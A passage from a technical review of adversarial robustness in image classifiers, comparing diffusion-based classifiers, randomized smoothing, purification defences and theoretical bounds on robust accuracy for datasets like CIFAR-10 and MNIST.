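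The formula gives the optimum for a distribution that contains only the photographs in the set. The photographs came from a different distribution, so the 100% does not estimate the Bayes-optimal classifier's robustness on new photographs.

### Trained diffusion classifiers

Chen and colleagues tested trained models on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The full version of their method first adjusts each image to make it more probable under the diffusion model, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255.

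| Classifier | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 | ℓ2 changes of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Diffusion classifier with image adjustment | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
| Likelihood from a score-based model | 95.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy-based model (JEM) | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% |
| Adversarial training with generated images | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |

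The full method scored 75.67% without any adversarial training, about the same as the 75.28% of the strongest adversarially trained network in Bunzel's 2026 review, although the two were tested on different sets of images. The third row gives reason to doubt that this result comes from how closely the method approximates Bayes' rule. The score-based classifier calculates log-likelihoods by integration and applies Bayes' theorem. It is more accurate on unaltered images than either diffusion classifier, yet it failed on every attacked image.

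The averaging over noise may explain more of the difference. A follow-up paper, *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), proves that a diffusion classifier's output can change only gradually as its input changes. The proof uses the averaging over Gaussian noise and the limited range of the network's outputs, and the same bound would hold for a model that had learned the distribution badly. The guarantee is weak, with an average certified ℓ2 length of 0.156.

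Randomized smoothing gives stronger guarantees. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. A statistical bound on the vote gives a perturbation length below which no attack can change the result. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, the best version was correct on 91.2% of unaltered images. It was correct with a guarantee on 82.2% at an ℓ2 length of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75.

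These figures are guarantees, so they are lower bounds on the robust accuracy achievable on real photographs. Apart from sampling error, any valid upper bound on robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 must be at least 70.7%. Computing the guarantees takes a hundred million or more network evaluations per image.

### Why cleaning an image helps

Many defences use a diffusion model only to clean an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. They add noise and then remove it, which is intended to remove the attack as well. An early evaluation of one such defence, DiffPure, measured its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 71%. Chen and colleagues reduced that to 44.53% with a better attack.

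Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that cleaning moved attacked CIFAR-10 images farther from the originals, increasing the ℓ2 distance from about 1.1 to 3.6. This contradicts the common explanation that cleaning moves an attacked image back toward the original.

Most of the apparent robustness came from randomness. Cleaning uses new random noise each time, so an attacker who computes a change for one draw is tested against a different one. The best changes for two draws had a correlation of 0.08. When Liu and Wei used the same noise for the attack and the test, robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet.

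The relevant figure depends on the purpose. Randomness can offer some protection against a real attacker, who may be unable to predict the noise. But a random classifier has no single decision boundary, and its minimal perturbation is well defined only once the noise is fixed. The lower figures are therefore the relevant ones for comparison with an optimal boundary.

The robustness that remains comes from compression. With the noise fixed, cleaning shrinks the region around an image, so two slightly different inputs end up closer together. The attack succeeds only if what is left of the change exceeds the classifier's minimal perturbation at the cleaned image. Liu and Wei varied the number of noise steps, and robust accuracy rose as compression became stronger:

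| Noise steps | Length of a random change after cleaning, relative to before | Robust accuracy with fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.30 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.20 | 35.3% |

Their analysis indicates that cleaning mainly shrinks changes that lead away from the surface on which natural images lie, and largely preserves changes along it. Fawzi and colleagues' modified classifier similarly removes the attacker's advantage from leaving the distribution. But the two operations differ, because moving to the nearest natural image, as that classifier does, could at most double the distance from the original, and cleaning more than tripled it.

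The randomness in Chen and colleagues' image adjustment raises a similar concern. With an ordinary classifier applied after the adjustment, averaging over the noise levels instead of picking one at random cut robust accuracy from 71.68% to 2.34%. With a diffusion classifier, the same change cut it only from 80.07% to 73.24%, so most of its measured robustness does not depend on this randomness. These tests used an approximate gradient for the adjustment step, and a stronger attack might lower the figures.

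More recent work uses diffusion models to help train classifiers, rather than classifying images by their likelihood under the diffusion model. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains small classifiers on the internal features of an unchanged diffusion model. These classifiers gain meaningful robustness with little computation but remain less robust than the best adversarially trained networks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that competitive models on RobustBench still rely on adversarial training. It improves that training by adding generated images and by aligning the classifier's features with those of a diffusion model.

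## Tests on real photographs

Nobody can write down the probability density of real photographs, so researchers can only examine the two reference points indirectly. One check is the transfer test mentioned earlier, in which Richardson and Weiss trained CNNs on their symmetric synthetic faces and tested them on real CelebA portraits. The table compares these networks with ones trained on real portraits.

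| Attribute | Trained on real portraits | Trained on synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|
| Male/female | 92.3% | 88.0% |
| Smiling | 89.5% | 85.6% |
| Bangs | 94.3% | 90.4% |
| Heavy makeup | 86.3% | 79.9% |
| Eyeglasses | 98.4% | 91.7% |

Accuracy falls by 3.9 to 6.7 percentage points. For eyeglasses, the error rate rises from 1.6% to 8.3%, perhaps because the blurry mixtures lose thin frames.

The transfer test doesn't show whether the optimal classifier for real portraits is robust. That depends on how much real portraits vary in the directions where they vary least, and Richardson and Weiss set this variation by hand in their synthetic faces. Suppose some combination of pixel values varied by only 0.001 among real smiling faces and by 0.1 among all others. The Bayes-optimal classifier for real portraits would rely on that difference and be fragile. A network trained on synthetic faces without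 the difference could still recognise most smiles, so the test result would be much the same.

### The same ranking on real images

Richardson and Weiss also trained and attacked classifiers on real portraits, using the same five attributes. The CNN and the linear SVM were again vulnerable to small changes, while the RBF SVM was vulnerable only to visible ones. Average accuracy on unaltered portraits was 92.5% for the CNN, 89.9% for the RBF SVM and 88.5% for the linear SVM. These accuracies are consistent with a test set of 300 images per attribute, so small differences on a single attribute may be due to chance.

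As on the synthetic faces, some attacks on the RBF SVM failed, and the mean perturbation lengths exclude those images. After the attack, the SVM still classified 32% of the eyeglasses images correctly. On the male/female and smiling tasks, its accuracy was within about one percentage point of what it would be if the attack had flipped every prediction, right or wrong, so the excluded images can hardly explain its apparent robustness on those two tasks.

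The ranking was the same on ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats against deer. On average, the RBF SVM was 7% less accurate than the CNN, and the linear SVM was 25% less accurate than the RBF SVM. The linear SVM's average accuracy was therefore at most about 70%, on tasks where guessing gives 50%. It was also the easiest to fool, so low accuracy alone does not make a classifier robust.

These results make it unlikely that the CNN's fragility is peculiar to the synthetic images. If the RBF SVM is as robust as it looks, a robust rule exists for real photographs, at the SVM's accuracy, though the earlier doubts about gradient attacks on such SVMs apply here too. The 7% accuracy gap could arise because real classes may have unequal variances, as Richardson and Weiss point out, in which case robustness may require some loss of accuracy. Or the SVM may have been badly tuned, since they made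 only a minimal search over its settings. Photographs have no known optimal classifier to decide between these explanations, as the synthetic faces do.

### Matching photographs of different classes

The transport formula for the lowest adversarial risk needs only two sets of points, not a density. Bhagoji and colleagues applied it to 2,000 training images from each of two classes. As in the earlier example with eight points, a maximum matching gives the lowest error rate that any classifier can have on these images under attack. This bound applies even to classifiers with perfect accuracy without an attack, unlike the generative-model ceilings that start from a classifier's existing errors.

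The classes were the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST (a set of greyscale clothing pictures), and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained networks fell short of the optimum on all three datasets, and the gap grew with the budget. Training stopped converging beyond an ℓ2 budget of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10.

Bhagoji and colleagues suspect that, at these budgets, an attacker's changes leave too many images near the boundary. This is plausible for MNIST, where a budget of 3.8 lets an attacker make two digits identical if they are up to 7.6 apart, and two digits typically differ by about 10. The explanation doesn't fit later results for CIFAR-10, which showed no conflicts between classes even at a budget of 2.

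Those results come from Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, who extended the method to any number of classes. Dohmatob had suggested splitting such problems into one class against all the rest. Dai and colleagues instead list every group of images, each from a different class, that an attacker could move to a single point. If image v has a share pᵥ of the probability, and qᵥ is the chance that a classifier labels it correctly under attack, the highest possible robust accuracy is the solution of

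maximise Σᵥ pᵥqᵥ subject to qᵥ ≥ 0 and Σ qᵥ ≤ 1 within every such group.

The limit of 1 holds because the classifier's probabilities at the shared point cannot add up to more than that.

Take three equally common images, one from each class, at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. If ε is below 0.5, the attacker can't move any two images to the same point. Between 0.5 and about 0.577, the attacker can move any two to their midpoint but can't bring all three together. A classifier that picks at random between the two candidate classes at each midpoint is then right half the time, while one that never guesses at random can protect only one image in three. Above 0.577, the attacker can move all three to the centre, and no classifier can be right more than a third of the time. Random guessing never helps in this way when there are only two classes.

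The number of groups grows very quickly. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, Dai and colleagues counted three million groups of three images and ten million groups of four. They could solve the problem exactly only for three classes with 1,000 images each. For all ten classes, they calculated a lower bound on the error rate by ignoring the larger groups and an upper bound by constructing a large set of images with no conflicts. The two bounds are nearly equal at small budgets, and including the millions of larger groups at ε = 3 did not change the lower bound.

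In the three-class CIFAR-10 problem (planes, birds and ships), a large network trained with TRADES could not get its error rate much below 60% at a budget where the optimal error rate was close to zero. Always answering "ship" would give an error rate of 67%. Larger networks helped a little at small budgets but not at larger ones.

For the ten-class problems, Dai and colleagues also compared the optimum with the best networks that had proven guarantees at the time.

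| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Lowest possible error on the training images | Error of the best certified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0% | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0% | 80% |

The certified figures overstate the gap somewhat, because a network may withstand an attack even when no one can prove that it does. They also date from 2023 or earlier. For CIFAR-10, the optimum on the training images is zero at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0. It is therefore also zero for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, whose ℓ2 length is at most 1.74. Current networks remain above that optimum, and the strongest one in Bunzel's 2026 review errs on about 25% of attacked images.

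Part of that 25% probably reflects the gap in accuracy that Schmidt and colleagues found between attacked training images and attacked test images, rather than a failure to fit the training images. But in Dai and colleagues' three-class problem, the networks failed even on their training images at larger perturbation budgets.

### Why a sample looks easier than its source

The zeros in the table occur because photographs from different classes are too far apart for the attacker to merge. Yang and colleagues reported in 2020 that the two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are about 0.21, or 54/255, apart in ℓ∞, and that test images are at least 0.22 from every training image of another class. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can merge two images only if they are within 16/255 of each other.

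Such a gap guarantees that giving every input the label of the nearest sampled image is perfectly robust on the sampled images. This rule does badly on new photographs because pixel-by-pixel similarity is a poor guide to what a picture shows.

The lowest possible adversarial risk on a random sample is also, on average, no higher than the lowest possible risk on the full distribution, so any bias is downward. Let f be the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk on the full distribution. Its average risk over random samples equals its true risk, and the best classifier for each sample does at least as well as f on that sample.

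The estimate from matching can be far lower than the true optimum. In the earlier example with 49,152 dimensions, the optimum is 50%, but the samples lie so far apart that matching gives an estimate of zero. A high estimate is therefore evidence of a real obstacle, but an estimate of zero is compatible with almost any true optimum.

Pydi and Jog report that, for cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, the lowest possible risk on the sampled images stays at zero up to an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255, about a sixth of the brightness range. But they likewise consider it unreasonable to expect a perfectly robust classifier for the true distribution under such strong attacks.

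To get a more informative bound, Pydi and Jog replaced every photograph with a Gaussian centred on it and paired the Gaussians. When σ was half the mean distance between photographs of the two classes, the lower bound on the risk at an ℓ2 budget of 3 rose from zero to 25%. They interpret this as a limit on any algorithm trained with that much added noise.

The noise in that calculation is enormous. By the earlier formula for two Gaussians, a pair at the mean distance D with σ = D/2 has an error rate of

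Φ(2ε/D − 1).

The bound is already 16% with no attacker. For it to be 25% at ε = 3, D must be about 18 and σ about 9, on a brightness scale that runs from 0 to 1. At that noise level, a viewer would see only static. The bound concerns accuracy on noisy images, so it does not apply to a network that trains on noisy images and then classifies clean ones.

### Ceilings from estimated Bayes error

A small σ gives a lowest possible risk of almost zero, and a large one can raise it to nearly 50%. Any method that fills in the space between photographs has to make this choice somehow. The choice matters for *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024), which concludes that existing certified networks are already close to a fundamental limit. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which a network provably gives the right label throughout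 the permitted region.

They reason that a robust classifier must give each image's label to everything within the budget around it. They treat this as blurring each class density over that region. The blurred densities overlap more than the originals, which raises the Bayes error. The ceiling subtracts this overlap and all the blurred probability within reach of the boundary.

For CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of 2/255, the calculated ceiling on certified accuracy is 67.49%. The best published result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which would leave less than five points for further improvement.

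Other results contradict this. An ℓ∞ change of 2/255 to a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43, so a guarantee at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 covers it. The randomized-smoothing classifiers described earlier had such a guarantee for 70.7% of images, which is above the ceiling. That test used only 512 images, so the margin alone would not be decisive. But the strongest adversarially trained network keeps 75.28% accuracy under attacks four times as large as the 2/255 change used for the ceiling. Unless those attacks miss a great many weaknesses, the ceiling is too low.

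One fault is in the formula itself, which can fail even when the densities are known exactly. For two Gaussians on a line with means 6 apart and σ = 0.5, the halfway rule has an adversarial risk of 2.3% at ε = 2, as calculated earlier. Zhang and Sun's formula gives an unavoidable error of 25%, more than 22 points above the risk this rule achieves. The formula in effect moves each input twice, first at random within the permitted region and then by the attack.

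This double counting probably matters little for CIFAR-10, because in thousands of dimensions a random shift moves an image much less toward the boundary than a deliberate shift of the same size. The density estimate is a more likely cause. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around every training image and sums them. If two photographs are 18 apart and their Gaussian bumps have σ = 1, the bumps barely overlap. With σ = 9, the best rule for telling which bump a point came from is wrong 16% of the time, even without an attack. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class in 3,072 dimensions, which is far too few to determine how the density behaves between images.

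Label noise contributes much less. Zhang and Sun put the ordinary Bayes error of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 at 3.1% to 5.2%. They also prove, under a strict definition of robustness, that with K classes the unavoidable robust error is at least K/(K − 1) times the Bayes error. For ten classes this lower bound is at most 5.8%, which would put the ceiling on robust accuracy at 94% or higher. The other 27 points or so come from the blurred density estimates.

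Even the estimate of a few percent is doubtful as a limit on benchmark scores, because the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of CIFAR-10 test images right, and no classifier can beat the Bayes error except by luck. The estimate and the benchmark score probably refer to different labels. Zhang and Sun report that when several people labelled the same CIFAR-10 images, they disagreed on more than a third of them. A single person's label is therefore somewhat random, but the benchmark has one fixed label per image, and a network can learn the labellers' habits.

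Label noise looks much more damaging under Zhang and Sun's strict definition, by which a classifier cannot be robust at an input whose label is at all uncertain. If one person in twenty disagrees about a third of the images, the Bayes error is only 1.7%, but no classifier can be robust on any of that third. If the classes are Gaussian, no classifier can be robust at any input, because the class densities are positive everywhere. When Zhang and Sun applied the definition to Moons, a simple two-dimensional dataset, the certified accuracy of a trained network fell from 84.24% to practically zero.

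Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, loosen the requirement by allowing a small share κ of the points around an image to have a different label. The ceiling on robust accuracy rises with κ, and the best rule picks the most common label in the region around the image.

This is a sensible standard for accidental disturbances, but it can hide weaknesses that an attacker would find. Suppose a flat decision boundary lies a tenth of the ℓ2 budget away from an image. In 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one in ten million random points within the budget lie beyond that boundary. The image therefore meets the standard for almost any κ, even though an attacker needs only a tenth of the budget to reach the boundary.

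### What people see in attacked images

Some of the answers counted as errors for robust networks may be correct. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best robust network under ℓ∞ attack. They estimated that people would label only about 90% of attacked images correctly, because some permitted changes produced images that no longer matched their original labels. They also extrapolated from networks of different sizes and predicted that robust accuracy would level off at around the same figure.

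The study was small, and its result depends on the attack. An attack on a robust network tends to add real features of another class, because little else fools the network, so people may find those images harder than images from attacks on an ordinary network. If the estimate is right, the best current accuracy of 75.28% is about 15 points below what people could achieve, although it is 25 points below a perfect score. On ImageNet, the best network that Reznik and colleagues list reaches 62.3% at 4/255. The CIFAR-10 estimate is not much help there, because the images, classes and budget are all different.

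Judging by people's answers, a perturbation of 8/255 sometimes changes what a picture shows, even though the closest training images of different classes are 54/255 apart. Between clear photographs of a bird and a plane, there are pictures that could be either one in the distance, and a blurry photograph may already be close to such a picture. A sample of 50,000 images contains few of these ambiguous neighbours, so matching does not detect the conflicts that people see.

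A network can also look better than it is when a perturbation changes what an image shows. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits within a permitted ℓ∞ budget so that people read them as different digits. Networks with proven robustness still gave the original labels. This counts as a success under adversarial risk, which compares the network's answer with the original label, but as a mistake under the error-region criterion. Training a network to ignore every change within the budget can therefore teach it to ignore changes that turn one digit into another.

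Neither the ℓ2 nor the ℓ∞ norm separates changes that alter what a person sees from changes that don't. Turning nine black pixels of an MNIST digit fully white has an ℓ2 length of 3, and in the right place this may be enough to close the top of a 4 and make it a 9. A change of the same length spread evenly over all 784 pixels brightens each by about 0.11 and leaves the digit obvious. The ℓ∞ norm is sensibly larger for the first change (1) than for the second (0.11), but it fails in other cases. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, half of each pixel's range, can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Moving a sharp-edged photograph sideways by one pixel can be a large change in both norms without altering what anyone sees.

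Perturbation lengths are still useful for comparing two classifiers on the same images in the same norm, provided the changes are small enough that people still see the original object. Richardson and Weiss found the lengths at which changes were invisible or obvious only for the face images they tested, so these thresholds would need to be checked separately for other images. For CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate suggests that the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is too large for some images.
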